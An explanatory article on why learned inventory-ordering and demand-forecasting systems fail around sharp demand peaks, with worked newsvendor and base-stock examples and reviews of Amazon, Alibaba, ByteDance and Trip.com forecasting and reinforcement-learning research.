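# Why learned inventory and pricing systems fail when demand shifts sharply

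## How a stock-ordering system decides, and what a sudden change in demand does to it

Inventory control means deciding how much of a product to order, and when, before knowing how much customers will buy. Ordering too little loses sales, while ordering too much ties up money and leads to markdowns or waste. Researchers in operations research, a branch of applied mathematics, have worked on the problem since the 1950s, and many retailers still rely on their formulas. In recent years large retailers have added software that learns from past data to forecast demand, place orders or set prices. Walmart has managed inventory with its own machine-learning software since around 2019, according to The Straits Times' *AI tools help brands curb Black Friday deals, from clothes to skincare* (2026), and Dick's Sporting Goods and Ross Stores have planned stock with AI weather forecasts for at least two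 years.

Such software works as long as demand behaves roughly as it did in the data it learned from. It performs poorly when demand jumps or collapses, which in retail happens most regularly at the end of the year. The National Retail Federation, the largest US retail trade group, expects Americans to spend $1.01 trillion in November and December 2026, 4.2% more than a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Retail group forecasts healthy holiday sales, in part due to inflation* (2026). Holiday spending makes up 19% of the industry's annual sales, and two months are about 17% of a year, so the peak is mild for retail as a whole. But some types of retailer depend on it more heavily, and a stock system orders individual products, whose sales can swing much more than the total.

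### The newsvendor problem

The simplest version of the ordering decision is the newsvendor problem. A newspaper seller chooses in the morning how many copies to buy, does not know how many people will want one, and cannot sell the leftovers the next day. Two costs matter. The underage cost, c_u, is the loss from being one unit short, usually the profit on a missed sale. The overage cost, c_o, is the loss on one unit too many. Write F(Q) for the probability that demand is Q or less. The order that minimises the expected cost is

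Q* = F⁻¹(c_u / (c_u + c_o))

where F⁻¹ turns a probability back into a quantity of demand. The fraction c_u / (c_u + c_o) is the critical ratio. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, restate this as a well-known result, and the reasoning behind it is short. Suppose the seller already plans to stock Q units and considers one more. With probability F(Q) the extra unit stays unsold and costs c_o. With probability 1 − F(Q) it sells and saves c_u. Adding units pays until the two sides balance, at c_o × F(Q) = c_u × (1 − F(Q)), and solving for F(Q) gives the critical ratio.

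Suppose a shop buys a jumper for $40, sells it for $70 and can clear it for $30 at the end of the season. The shop loses $30 for each jumper it is short and $10 for each one left over, so the critical ratio is 30/(30 + 10), or 0.75. If demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, the shop should stock the 75th percentile of demand, which is about 120 jumpers.

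If demand turns out to be 300, the shop misses 180 sales and $5,400 of profit. If demand is 40, it has 80 jumpers too many and loses $800 on them. The formula is correct in both cases, but the error is in F, the estimate of how demand varies, which was based on a calmer period. A higher critical ratio makes the order depend more on the upper end of that estimate, where there is the least data. At a ratio of 0.95, the same shop would stock about 149 jumpers.

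### Reordering every week

A shop that reorders every week has a harder problem, because unsold stock carries over to the next week and each order arrives after a delay, called the lead time. Under the usual method, the base-stock rule, the retailer calculates its inventory position, which is the stock on hand plus the stock ordered but not yet received, and orders enough to bring it up to a target.

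An order placed now, with a lead time of L weeks, has to see the shop through 1 + L weeks of demand. The target, in the form that Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, use, is therefore

B = (1 + L) × m + z × √(1 + L) × s

where m is the mean of weekly demand, s is its standard deviation and z depends on the critical ratio (0 for a ratio of 0.5, about 1.64 for 0.95). The first term covers expected demand. The second is safety stock, and it grows only with the square root of the period because independent weekly ups and downs partly cancel. With no lead time and normally distributed demand, B is the newsvendor answer again.

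In practice the rule is an approximation. Few customers wait when a shelf is empty. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys in which 15% to 23% of customers were willing to delay a purchase. The retailer loses most of the other sales. With both lost sales and lead times, the best order is notoriously hard to calculate even for a single product, and when lead times are long, a retailer may do better by ordering the same amount every week than by following a base-stock rule. Lead times also vary, so a later order can arrive before an earlier one.

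### A two-week peak, week by week

Suppose customers want 100 units of a product each week, except in weeks 5 and 6, when they want 300. The retailer's forecast is the mean demand over the last four weeks. Orders arrive two weeks after the retailer places them, so the target position is three times the forecast, with no safety stock. Each week the retailer orders first, then receives the delivery due that week, then sells. Assume for now that it can count the customers it turns away.

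| Week | Demand | Forecast | Target | Position before ordering | Order | Delivery | Sold | Lost | Left at week's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 300 | 100 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| 6 | 300 | 150 | 450 | 200 | 250 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| 7 | 100 | 200 | 600 | 350 | 250 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 100 | 200 | 600 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 100 | 0 | 150 |
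| 9 | 100 | 200 | 600 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 100 | 0 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 150 | 450 | 500 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 300 |
| 11 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 300 |
| 12 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| 13 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 14 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

In an ordinary week, the retailer has 200 units on the way and orders 100 more to reach its target of 300. Week 5 begins the same way, so the retailer has only 100 units to sell and loses 200 sales. By the start of week 6, the forecast has risen to 150 and the retailer orders 250 units, which will not arrive until week 8. It loses another 200 sales, for a total of 400.

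In week 7 demand is back to normal. Both peak weeks are now among the last four, so the forecast is 200, and it stays there until week 9. The retailer orders another 250 units. The two large orders arrive in weeks 8 and 9, and at the end of week 9 the retailer has 300 surplus units instead of the usual none. It then orders nothing for three weeks. Earlier orders are still arriving, so the surplus doesn't start to shrink until week 12. It is gone at the end of week 14, eight weeks after the peak ended. The surplus at the end of each week adds up to 1,350 unit-weeks of storage. The forecast that stays too high after the peak is an example of the carry-over effect, which neural forecasters can also produce.

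The peak and the lead time both last two weeks, so no order placed in response to week 5's demand can arrive before the peak is over. The 400 lost sales therefore have little to do with how well the forecast follows recent demand. To serve those customers, the retailer had to order 300 units in week 3 and again in week 4, which it could do only if it knew the date of the peak in advance.

The surplus, by contrast, arises because recent demand doesn't show whether the increase will last. At the start of week 7, the last four weeks of demand are 100, 100, 300 and 300. These figures fit two explanations equally well: a peak that has just ended, for which the right target is 300, and a lasting tripling of demand, for which it is 900. Using the mean gives a target of 600, which is wrong in either case. Safety stock would increase the surplus. If the retailer estimated it from the same four weeks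 at a critical ratio of 0.95, it would add about 285 units and raise the week 7 target to 885.

A common safeguard is to cap each order. Baek and colleagues limit orders to about one period's demand plus a margin, because an uncapped rule can order far too much after a burst of high demand. In the example, capping each order at one week's forecast reduces storage from 1,350 unit-weeks to 1,050. The surplus still reaches 300, though not until the end of week 11, and still takes until the end of week 14 to clear.

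### When the sales record hides the peak

Most shops record their sales but cannot count the customers they turn away when stock runs out. Recorded sales therefore equal demand or the available stock, whichever is smaller. Demand hidden by a stockout is called censored demand.

Suppose a retailer treats its sales as demand over the same eleven weeks. In each of weeks 5 and 6, it has 100 units and sells 100, so its forecast and orders stay at 100. It loses the same 400 sales as the retailer with full information, but no surplus builds up. It therefore does better over the eleven weeks, because it pays for no extra storage.

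The system has also learned nothing about the peak, which affects its forecast a year later. Retail forecasting models commonly use sales from a year earlier as an input. The model in *DriftGuard* (Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa, 2026), for instance, includes sales from 364 days earlier. For this product that figure will be 100, and a model trained on it will forecast another ordinary week when customers want 300 again. A retailer that runs out every Christmas can therefore keep recording sales that show no Christmas peak.

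More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. Kumar and Mouchtaki study a retailer choosing its stock from past sales alone. They measure regret, which is how much the retailer's expected cost exceeds that of someone who knows the true distribution of demand, in the worst case over all possible distributions. If past stock never exceeded some level, the retailer cannot use the sales data to distinguish between two distributions that differ only above that level. The standard statistical correction, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, comes from survival analysis, where some patients leave a study early. It shifts the weight of each cut-off observation to higher values, but it also stops improving after a few tens of observations.

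Kumar and Mouchtaki found that a little deliberate overstocking can greatly reduce a demand estimator's worst-case regret. With 50 observations, replacing one censored observation with one taken at a high stock level cut that regret by about 23.5%, and replacing five cut it by about 61%. These are mathematical results for demand that does not change over time. To learn about demand during a peak event, a retailer would have to overstock during the peak itself, when extra stock is riskier and there is only one chance a year to try it.

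*Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (Van der Haar, Willems and colleagues, 2026) lets the order depend on inputs such as the date, but its method has the same limit. For every combination of inputs, it needs some uncensored observations at the relevant level of demand, and the upper quantiles, which matter most when shortages are expensive, are the most likely to be hidden. The method also requires that, for given inputs, demand does not depend on how much the shop stocked. If empty shelves set off panic buying, that condition fails, and no amount of data can determine demand without further assumptions.

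Online shops can also use visits to a product's page, which continue after the product sells out. Madeka and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, multiply those visits by the product's usual rate of purchases per visit and add the result to recorded sales. If a sold-out product gets 1,000 visits and 5% of visits normally end in a purchase, they add 50 units. This recovers much of the demand that a stockout hides, but it assumes that the usual rate still applies, which is less certain during a sale or a panic.

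### Three ways to build the system

The oldest design is predict-then-optimise, in which one model forecasts demand and a separate rule turns the forecast into an order, as in the worked example. The forecast is normally a distribution instead of a single number. In one of the baselines that Madeka and colleagues describe, a neural network estimates the 50th and 90th percentiles of demand, the system fits a smooth curve through them, and the critical ratio determines which point on the curve becomes the target. Because the forecast is separate from the order, a planner can spot an absurd forecast when demand shifts and overwrite it. The design's weakness is that engineers tune the forecaster for accuracy, which is not the same as profit. An error of 50 units in a weekly forecast becomes an error of 150 in the target when the lead time is two weeks, and being 50 short can cost far more than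 being 50 over.

A reinforcement-learning policy removes the step in between. It is a trained function that takes the current state (stock, orders on the way, recent demand, prices, the distance to public holidays) and returns an order. Training adjusts the function to maximise a reward over many periods, typically revenue minus the cost of goods. Amazon does this by replaying past demand in a simulator. The policy can therefore account for things a base-stock rule ignores, such as how lost sales and variable lead times interact. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, describe a move towards reinforcement learning at Alibaba and successful experiments at Amazon. They also mention a related system at JD.com, where a network learned to imitate the orders that would have been best in hindsight.

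The policy produces no forecast that a planner could correct, and it still depends partly on recent averages. In the Amazon design, the order is the network's output multiplied by the product's mean demand over recent periods, which lets one network handle both slow and fast sellers. After a peak that multiplier is too high, much like the four-week mean in the example, so the order will be too large unless the network has learned to compensate.

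The newest design is the language-model agent, a large language model that receives data and makes the decision itself. In Baek and colleagues' set-up, the model gets a new message each period with the stock on hand, the orders on the way, the history of demand and any written context, such as a product description or the date. It replies with an order and its reasons, and can leave itself a short note for later periods, such as that demand has moved from about 100 to about 200.

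Such an agent needs no training on the retailer's own sales, and it can already draw on general knowledge, such as the fact that swimwear sells in summer. Retailers can also combine it with the older base-stock rule. The agent can either receive the rule's recommendation and assumptions (steady demand, deliveries on time) and override the recommendation if needed, or supply only a forecast from which the rule calculates the order. Baek and colleagues give their agents the true demand even after a stockout, as in the first run of the worked example, so the agents don't face the censored demand that most shops do.

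### Distribution shift, and three situations that differ

All three designs learn from data, so all are exposed to distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. Formally, the joint distribution of the inputs, X, and the quantity to predict, Y, differs between training and use, as in *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025). *Drift Happens* (2026) uses "concept drift" for the narrower case in which the same inputs come to require a different prediction, while Alam and colleagues use it for any change in the joint distribution.

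The worked example contains both kinds of change. At the start of week 5 the input is still four weeks of 100, but the right forecast is now 300, which is concept drift. At the start of week 7 the input itself has changed to 100, 100, 300, 300, a pattern new to the retailer. The classification depends on what data the system receives. If that data includes a calendar marking week 5 as a sale week, the input for week 5 differs from the input for week 4. The change is then an unusual input rather than concept drift, and a system can learn how to respond to unusual inputs if it has had enough examples of them.

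Peak events such as Christmas are hard to forecast because the system usually has few past examples to learn from. The date is known and the pattern returns; *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) treats the change of seasons as drift that recurs. But a retailer with three years of records has data from only three Christmases, and none for a product launched this spring. Training one model on many products helps with the new product, but it helps less with predicting how this Christmas will differ from the last, because all the products share the same three Christmases. The stock has to be on its way before the peak starts, so most of the order is based on those few examples.

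A shock, such as an earthquake or a pandemic, comes without such notice. The system's inputs don't include the event in advance, and its past data may contain nothing similar. The first evidence is the unusual demand itself, and the first useful order arrives one lead time later. In the example, that order arrives in week 8 for a change that began in week 5. The inputs also don't show how long the new level of demand will last. Alam and colleagues compare holiday-only and everyday changes by artificially altering historical sales. Cutting demand by 40% on holidays alone lowers forecast accuracy from 95.2% to 87.4%, while cutting it by 20% every day lowers accuracy from 95.5% to 68.3%. These changes are simple formulas applied to old data, so the figures are evidence about arithmetic more than about real disasters. They do show why a moderate change that affects every day can do more damage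 than a severe one on a few days.

The reversal of a trend is harder to notice, because nothing looks unusual when it begins. Suppose sales have grown by 10 units a week and now stand at 200. A system that extends the trend will forecast 220 in two weeks. If sales instead start to fall by 10 a week, they will be 180 by then, and the forecast will be 40 units too high. The error grows with the delay between decision and sale. At ten weeks, the forecast would be 300 and actual sales 100. This is a pure case of concept drift, because the same inputs that always preceded growth now precede a decline. A four-week mean avoids extrapolation, but as a forecast of next week's sales it is 25 units too low throughout the rise and 25 too high once the fall has lasted a few weeks.

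## Amazon's sales forecasts during and after a peak

The four-week mean in the worked example stayed too high after the peak because it gave the two peak weeks the same weight as ordinary ones. Amazon's forecasters are neural networks that use far more than recent sales, but their forecasts can also stay too high after a peak. Wolff, Olivares and colleagues (2024), who work at Amazon, call this the carry-over effect in *SPADE Split Peak Attention DEcomposition*. They report that forecasting errors around peaks raise storage and operating costs and often force staff to correct the forecasts by hand.

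### How the networks use recent demand

*A Multi-Horizon Quantile Recurrent Forecaster* (Wen, Torkkola and colleagues, 2017) introduced MQCNN, the older of Amazon's two networks. MQCNN forecasts each product's weekly demand up to a year ahead. An encoder compresses the product's history into a list of numbers, and a decoder turns that list into forecasts.

The encoder uses convolutions, small sets of weights that slide along the history and combine the values of several weeks. The lower layers combine neighbouring weeks, and the higher layers combine weeks further apart. The decoder adds what Amazon knows about the future, such as holidays and planned promotions, to the encoder's summary of the history. For each future week, it outputs several quantiles of demand, for example the median and the 90th percentile.

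Recent demand strongly influences the summary because it is usually the best guide to future demand. Wen and colleagues tested several encoders on about 60,000 Amazon products. Feeding the last 52 weeks of demand directly into a related network improved its accuracy, which they attributed to past demand being the most predictive information available. However, the most recent values are the most misleading in the week after a sale.

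The history also includes markers for past events, so in principle the network could learn to give less weight to a week marked as a sale. But only a few weeks a year follow a major peak, and in most other weeks the network forecasts well by staying close to recent demand. MQCNN also compresses all its information about the past into one summary, which the decoder uses for every future week. If that summary reflects high recent demand, the forecasts for all the following weeks can be too high.

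Eisenach, Patel and Madeka (2020) tried to fix this in *MQTransformer* with a newer network, MQT. It keeps the convolutional encoder but stores a summary for every past week instead of only the latest one. For each future week, an attention mechanism compares that week's events with those of each past week. The closer the match, the more weight that past week's summary gets, and the decoder receives the weighted sum. A forecast for next Christmas can therefore draw directly on the summary from last Christmas, and a forecast for an ordinary week in January can draw on other ordinary weeks.

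Eisenach and colleagues trained both networks on about 2 million products in Amazon's US store, using data from 2015 to 2018, and tested them on the following year. At one of three seasonal peaks, the attention-based MQT's error was 13.5% lower than MQCNN's for median forecasts and 33% lower for 90th-percentile forecasts. In the weeks after peaks, which they scored separately, its error was only 1.3% and 2.2% lower, respectively.

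One likely reason is that attention changes which summaries the decoder uses but not what is in them. The summary for the week after Christmas still includes Christmas demand, and the decoder also receives the latest summary directly.

### Measuring the error

Amazon trains and scores these networks with the quantile loss, which penalises forecasts that are too low and too high at different rates. For actual demand y and a forecast ŷ of quantile q, it is

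L = q × max(y − ŷ, 0) + (1 − q) × max(ŷ − y, 0)

Suppose the 90th-percentile forecast for a week is 200 units. If demand is 300, the forecast is 100 units too low and the loss is 0.9 × 100, or 90. If demand is 100, the forecast is 100 too high and the loss is 0.1 × 100, or 10. If 200 were the median forecast instead, q would be 0.5 and the loss would be 50 in both cases.

Minimizing the quantile loss is the newsvendor problem again, with an underage cost of q and an overage cost of 1 − q. The critical ratio is q, so the forecast with the lowest expected loss is the q-th quantile of demand. The 90th-percentile loss therefore penalizes the carry-over effect only lightly, because a forecast that is too high adds only a ninth as much loss as one that is too low by the same amount.

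Amazon scores a whole network by its weighted quantile loss, which is the sum of the losses over all products and weeks divided by total demand. This score can improve even when the forecasts for a few weeks get much worse. Suppose a product has a loss of 5 in each of 50 ordinary weeks and a loss of 50 in each of the two weeks after a peak, for a total of 350. A new network lowers the ordinary losses to 4 but raises the post-peak losses to 60. The total falls by about 9%, to 320, although the forecasts after the peak are 20% worse.

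The total error also depends mostly on popular products. A 10% error on a product that sells 10,000 units counts a thousand times as much as a 10% error on one that sells 10. Wolff, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *SPADE-S* that this leads networks to forecast slow sellers poorly, and that the aggregate score makes the problem hard to notice.

### Separating peak weeks from ordinary weeks

SPADE, the network that Wolff, Olivares and colleagues designed to prevent carry-over, removes peaks from the history before the encoder processes it. It forecasts ordinary demand and peak demand separately, in four steps:

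1. **Mark the events.** A mask labels each past and future week 1 if it contains a known promotion, deal or holiday, and 0 otherwise.
2. **Filter the history.** The network replaces the values in each past peak week with those from the last ordinary week before it. The encoder then summarises this filtered history.
3. **Forecast the peaks.** A separate attention module, which uses only past peak weeks, estimates how much each future event will add to demand. In weeks without an event, it adds nothing.
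4. **Add the two forecasts.** The final forecast is the ordinary forecast plus the event's addition.

In the worked example, demand in the four weeks before week 7 was 100, 100, 300 and 300. The mask marks the last two weeks as a peak, so the filtered history is 100 in every week. The four-week mean then gives a forecast of 100 and a target of 300, which are correct if the peak is over.

The third step prevents the lost sales. If earlier peaks show that the event adds 200 units a week, the forecast for weeks 5 and 6 is 300. An order placed in week 3 has to cover weeks 3 to 5, so the target is 100 + 100 + 300, or 500, and the retailer orders 300 units instead of 100. It orders another 300 in week 4 and then goes back to 100 a week, with no lost sales and no surplus.

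This works only if demand returns to normal after the event. *Contextual Deconvolution for Variance-Stable Demand Sensing* (2026) supports that assumption for ordinary promotions. It estimates how long an event's effect lasts for 500 products in M5, a public retail sales dataset. For food and household goods, the typical effect fell below 10% of its peak immediately after the day of the event. For hobby goods, this took about ten days.

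If demand rises permanently during a sale, though, the filter removes the first evidence of the change, and the network can't detect it until ordinary weeks return. The estimated peak will also be too small if past stockouts hid part of the demand.

SPADE's most important limit is that users must specify in advance which weeks are events. The filter therefore treats a shock as ordinary demand, and its effects can still carry over into later forecasts. Wolff and colleagues suggest detecting peaks automatically in future work. That would help with past surges, but a real-time detector would face the same problem as the retailer in week 7. Some retailers instead have people remove one-off events from the sales record afterwards.

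### Results for 2023

Wolff and colleagues trained SPADE, MQCNN and MQT on data from 2019 to 2022 and tested them on 2023 data. The data covered hundreds of millions of product series in several countries. The table gives each model's weighted quantile loss relative to MQT's, so MQT scores 1.000 and lower is better.

| Weeks scored | Quantile | MQCNN | MQT | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weeks | 50th | 1.184 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
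| All weeks | 90th | 1.199 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| During peaks | 50th | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.967 |
| During peaks | 90th | 1.007 | 1.000 | 0.956 |
| After peaks, worst-affected series | 50th | 0.939 | 1.000 | 0.701 |
| After peaks, worst-affected series | 90th | 0.938 | 1.000 | 0.773 |

Across all series, SPADE's error after peaks was 4.5% lower than MQT's. For the series that holidays and promotions affected most, it was 30% lower for the median and 23% lower for the 90th percentile. During peaks, SPADE's error was 3% to 4% lower.

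Overall, the error of MQCNN, the older network, was 18% to 20% higher than MQT's. After peaks, however, MQCNN was about 6% better than MQT on the worst-affected series. A retailer that chose between them on the overall score would have picked MQT and got less accurate post-peak forecasts for those series. SPADE's benefit is also hard to see in the overall score, because its total error is less than 1% below MQT's.

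This reverses the earlier result, in which MQT was slightly better than MQCNN after peaks. The two tests are not directly comparable. The earlier one used 2018–19 data on US products and scored post-peak weeks in general, while the later one covers several countries and makes this comparison only for the worst-affected series. Wolff and colleagues suspect that MQT's summaries retained more of the peak in the newer data, but they did not test that explanation directly.

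The 30% figure also needs some caution, because the paper does not explain how the worst-affected series were chosen. If they were the series where MQT had made its largest errors, almost any other network would look better on them, because part of an unusually large error is bad luck. The 4.5% improvement across all series doesn't have this problem. Nobody outside Amazon can repeat the test, since the data is private.

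A smaller experiment on public data tested the filter more directly. Wolff and colleagues took 555 monthly series of Australian tourism, added artificial peaks and trained each network ten times. Filtering alone reduced MQT's post-peak error by about 6% for the median forecast and 15% for the 90th percentile. Adding the separate peak module increased the reductions to 10% and 16%, so most of the benefit for MQT came from keeping the peaks out of the encoder. MQCNN's error fell by 17% and 18% with the filter, but the 17% is uncertain because the median results varied widely between training runs.

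Amazon has used SPADE in its retail operations. According to the *SPADE-S* paper, the network could forecast accurately worldwide with one model, which let the company consolidate its forecasting systems. The successor, SPADE-S, still filters peaks out of the history. Neither paper measures the effect on lost sales or surplus stock, so the evidence covers forecast accuracy but not any savings.

### Predicting the size of the peak

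The Temporal-Aligned Transformer (TAT), a later network from Amazon researchers, focuses on the peak itself. In *TAT*, Zhao, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025) argue that MQT uses event information too loosely, because it compares past demand with future events without first matching that demand to the events that occurred at the time. TAT's encoder uses attention to link past demand to past holidays and promotions, and its decoder uses attention to link the forecasts to coming events. The network then multiplies each forecast by a correction based on details of the coming events, such as the type of promotion and the size of the discount.

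Zhao and colleagues tested TAT on hundreds of thousands of Amazon products in two regions, using two large annual sales. They forecast one sale three weeks ahead and the other 23 weeks ahead. In the first region, TAT's error on the three-week forecasts was 8% lower than MQT's for the median and 19% lower for the 90th percentile. In the second region, where the peaks were less sharp, the reductions were 1% and 9%.

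At 23 weeks, TAT's advantage was smaller. In the first region, the error fell by 3% for the median and 5% for the 90th percentile. In the second, it fell by 3% for the median but rose by 3% for the 90th percentile. For goods with a lead time of several months, the 23-week forecast determines the order, so most of TAT's improvement comes too late to help.

The paper highlights an improvement of up to 30%, but this was not measured against MQT, the strongest of Amazon's older networks in the test. The test also covers only one year, leaves out SPADE and does not score forecasts for the weeks after the peaks. Zhao and colleagues report no live use of TAT.

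### Giving the forecast campaign and holiday knowledge

All of these networks receive events as numbers or labels, such as a 1 for a week with a promotion. But much of what a retailer knows is in text. A Halloween label, for instance, does not identify a product as a costume. In *LLMForecaster*, Zhang, Arvin and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to adjust an existing forecast using text about the product. They found statistically significant improvements for several groups of products with holiday surges.

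*EventCast* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a system from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, uses a language model to interpret the events. It starts from records that an online shopping platform's staff already keep: campaign calendars, holiday schedules, rules for discounts and free shipping, and informal notes full of abbreviations. For each date, the language model uses these records to answer a fixed set of questions, such as whether the date is a holiday, which day of the holiday it is, whether the holiday applies to the whole country or to one state, and whether there is free shipping and above what order value.

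The language model condenses its answers into a short summary but does not forecast sales. A smaller network converts the summary into numbers and combines them with the last 14 days of demand. It produces one estimate from the demand trend and another that takes the events into account. The forecast is a weighted average of the two.

General knowledge matters because the effect of a holiday can change direction within days. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, demand rises steeply towards the end of Ramadan, when a large promotion coincides with preparations for the festival that follows. Demand then collapses as people celebrate and many businesses close, so a single label for the whole period would miss the change. General knowledge also matters because EventCast retrains each week on only the latest 13 months of data, which contain just one or two examples of most annual holidays.

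Hu and colleagues tested the system on more than 90,000 daily records from four countries, covering January to August 2025. During events, its mean absolute error, the average size of its errors regardless of direction, was 44.9% lower than that of ChronosX, the best competing model. The paper's headline reduction of 57.0% comes from a single country. Over all days, the reduction was about 7%, so nearly all the advantage came from events.

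The comparison was reasonably fair because the competing models received the same event summaries. Removing the summaries from EventCast raised its error four days ahead during events from 0.624 to 3.625, in the paper's normalised units. But the same information made two other models worse at forecasting one day ahead, by about 9% and 29%. Event information can therefore make forecasts worse if a network combines it badly with recent demand.

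EventCast has been in live operation since March 2025. Warehouse managers use its forecasts to plan staffing, and other teams use them to allocate stock and prepare campaigns. It forecasts only one to four days ahead, partly because the platform finalises many promotions shortly before they start. That is enough time to schedule workers or move stock between warehouses, but not to reorder goods with a two-week lead time, like those in the worked example.

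*ReasonCast* (2026) describes a similar division of work. Its language model can skip ordinary dates when the numerical forecast is reliable, but it has to assess every holiday and major sale. It estimates the direction, shape and size of the change in demand, using last year's event for comparison where possible. In one example, it estimates that laptop demand around International Women's Day will average 1.2 times the current level over seven days and peak at 1.4 times on 8 March. A separate forecasting model produces the final numbers.

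### Agents that revise a finished forecast

A language model can also edit a forecast after another system has produced it. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, built an agent that does this at the travel company Trip.com. The original forecast comes from TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model trained on many kinds of data. The agent can look up holidays, retrieve past sales and consult notes on its earlier errors. It can then scale the forecast over a range of dates or replace individual values, but it cannot change the sales history or the original forecast. Each revision goes into a log with the evidence for it and a confidence level, so a planner can check or undo it.

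The researchers tested the agent on daily ticket sales for one domestic air route in China, where sales fall sharply during the Spring Festival instead of peaking. In a 23-day forecast made on 1 February 2026, TimesFM predicted between 842 and 1,449 tickets a day (in rescaled units) for the official holiday from 15 to 23 February, as if these were ordinary days.

The agent looked up sales from the previous year's festival, which had been between 347 and 523 a day, and replaced each day's forecast with the sales from the matching day. It also lowered the forecast for the six days before the holiday, because sales had already been falling at the same point in 2025. The average percentage error during the holiday dropped from 263% to 33%. Prophet, an older statistical model with access to the holiday calendar, had an error of 156%.

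The festival's date follows the lunar calendar, so simple comparisons with the previous year are unreliable. The 2025 holiday began on 28 January. A model that used sales from 364 days earlier, as the one in *DriftGuard* does, would have compared the 2026 holiday with 16 to 24 February 2025, after the festival had ended. The agent compared the 2026 holiday with the 2025 holiday instead.

Still, its forecast for the holiday was essentially a copy of last year's sales, and a fixed rule that aligned the two festivals could have produced a similar one. Liao and colleagues did not compare the agent with such a rule, and they gave TimesFM no holiday information. Their results therefore show the value of knowing about the holiday more clearly than the value of using a language model to apply that knowledge.

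A longer test covered 126 days and four holidays. The agent had the lowest error during all four holidays, but its mean absolute error over the whole period was 186, slightly worse than Prophet's 183. The published figures imply that its error on the 106 non-holiday days averaged about 205, almost the same as TimesFM's 204 and well above Prophet's 153. The agent had improved the original forecast for the holidays but largely left its weaknesses on other days uncorrected.

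The researchers ran the agent with and without its notes on past errors in two ordinary weeks. The notes raised the percentage error from 12.4% to 13.2% in one week and lowered it from 8.0% to 5.2% in the other. All of these results come from a single air route, and the researchers report no live use. The agent only edits forecasts, whereas other language-model agents place the orders themselves.

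## Reinforcement learning that orders stock at Amazon and Alibaba

The systems in the previous section forecast demand, while a reinforcement-learning policy decides how much to order. Amazon has tried such policies on thousands of products, and Alibaba now uses one for everything it sells itself on Tmall, its consumer shopping platform. In most live tests, these policies either held less stock than the older systems without losing sales, or held more and sold more. But almost none of the published results cover peak events such as Christmas, so they are weaker evidence for those periods than for ordinary months.

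### Practising on past demand

Reinforcement learning usually needs a lot of trial and error, and no retailer can afford to place millions of bad orders. Madeka and colleagues therefore train Amazon's policy on replayed historical data. They assume the retailer's orders do not affect demand, prices, purchase costs or lead times. If so, customers would have wanted the same amount each week whatever the retailer had ordered, so a simulator can keep the recorded demand and recalculate only the stock.

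For each product and week, the simulator goes through four steps:

1. The policy receives the data available at the time and returns an order. The simulator charges the purchase cost.
2. Earlier orders that are due arrive and join the stock on hand.
3. Customers buy either the recorded demand or the available stock, whichever is smaller. The retailer loses any other sales.
4. Unsold stock carries over to the next week.

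Each week's reward is revenue minus purchase costs. Replaying past demand in training keeps real spikes that a simple probability distribution would smooth away. But the replayed data contains only peaks that actually happened, and training on it repeatedly adds no new ones.

Many reinforcement-learning methods vary orders at random and reinforce the variations that earn more. DirectBackprop, which Madeka and colleagues introduced, instead calculates how the total reward would change if each weight in the network changed slightly, then adjusts all the weights to raise the reward. It can do this because every step in the simulator is simple arithmetic. Ordinary neural networks train the same way, but DirectBackprop's calculation also accounts for changes in stock levels.

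Suppose the simulator replays the two-week peak from the worked example for a jumper that costs $40 and sells for $70. An extra jumper ordered in week 3 arrives in week 5, when the shop is turning customers away, and earns $30. The calculation therefore favours a larger order when the inputs resemble those of week 3. In an ordinary week with enough stock on the way, an extra jumper costs $40 immediately and brings in money only much later, if at all, so the calculation favours a smaller order.

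Training adds up these adjustments over all products and weeks. The network can treat week 3 differently only if its inputs distinguish that week from others, for example by the time until the next public holiday. Even then, most of the adjustments come from ordinary weeks.

The assumption that orders affect nothing else is also least likely to hold when demand peaks. Rawat (2026) argues in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that a method like this suffices only while a system's decisions do not change the process that generates its data. When every retailer wants more stock at once, a large order may arrive late or incomplete. Madeka and colleagues' simulator draws lead times from a forecast and assumes that suppliers deliver every order in full. They warn that such gaps between simulation and reality can make comparisons between policies meaningless. For instance, a policy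 that always buys more may do better in reality than in the simulator, because its extra stock covers the weeks when suppliers deliver too little.

### Amazon's backtest and live trials

Madeka and colleagues first tested the policy on past data for 80,000 products from April 2017 to August 2019. They trained it on the first 104 weeks and tested it on the last 19, scoring each policy against an oracle, an imaginary buyer who knows future demand, prices and lead times. When a newsvendor rule set the starting stock, DirectBackprop earned 79% of the oracle's reward and the newsvendor rule earned 65%.

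Another simple rule earned 74%. It divides the newsvendor target by the product's average lead time and orders 2.5 times the result, where 2.5 weeks is the median lead time across products. This rule therefore achieved almost two-thirds of the improvement over the newsvendor rule without any learning.

The 19 test weeks run from about April to August 2019, so they include no Christmas, though the training data include the Christmases of 2017 and 2018. The test weeks do include Amazon's Prime Day sale in July, but the scores are totals for the whole period and don't show results for the sale separately.

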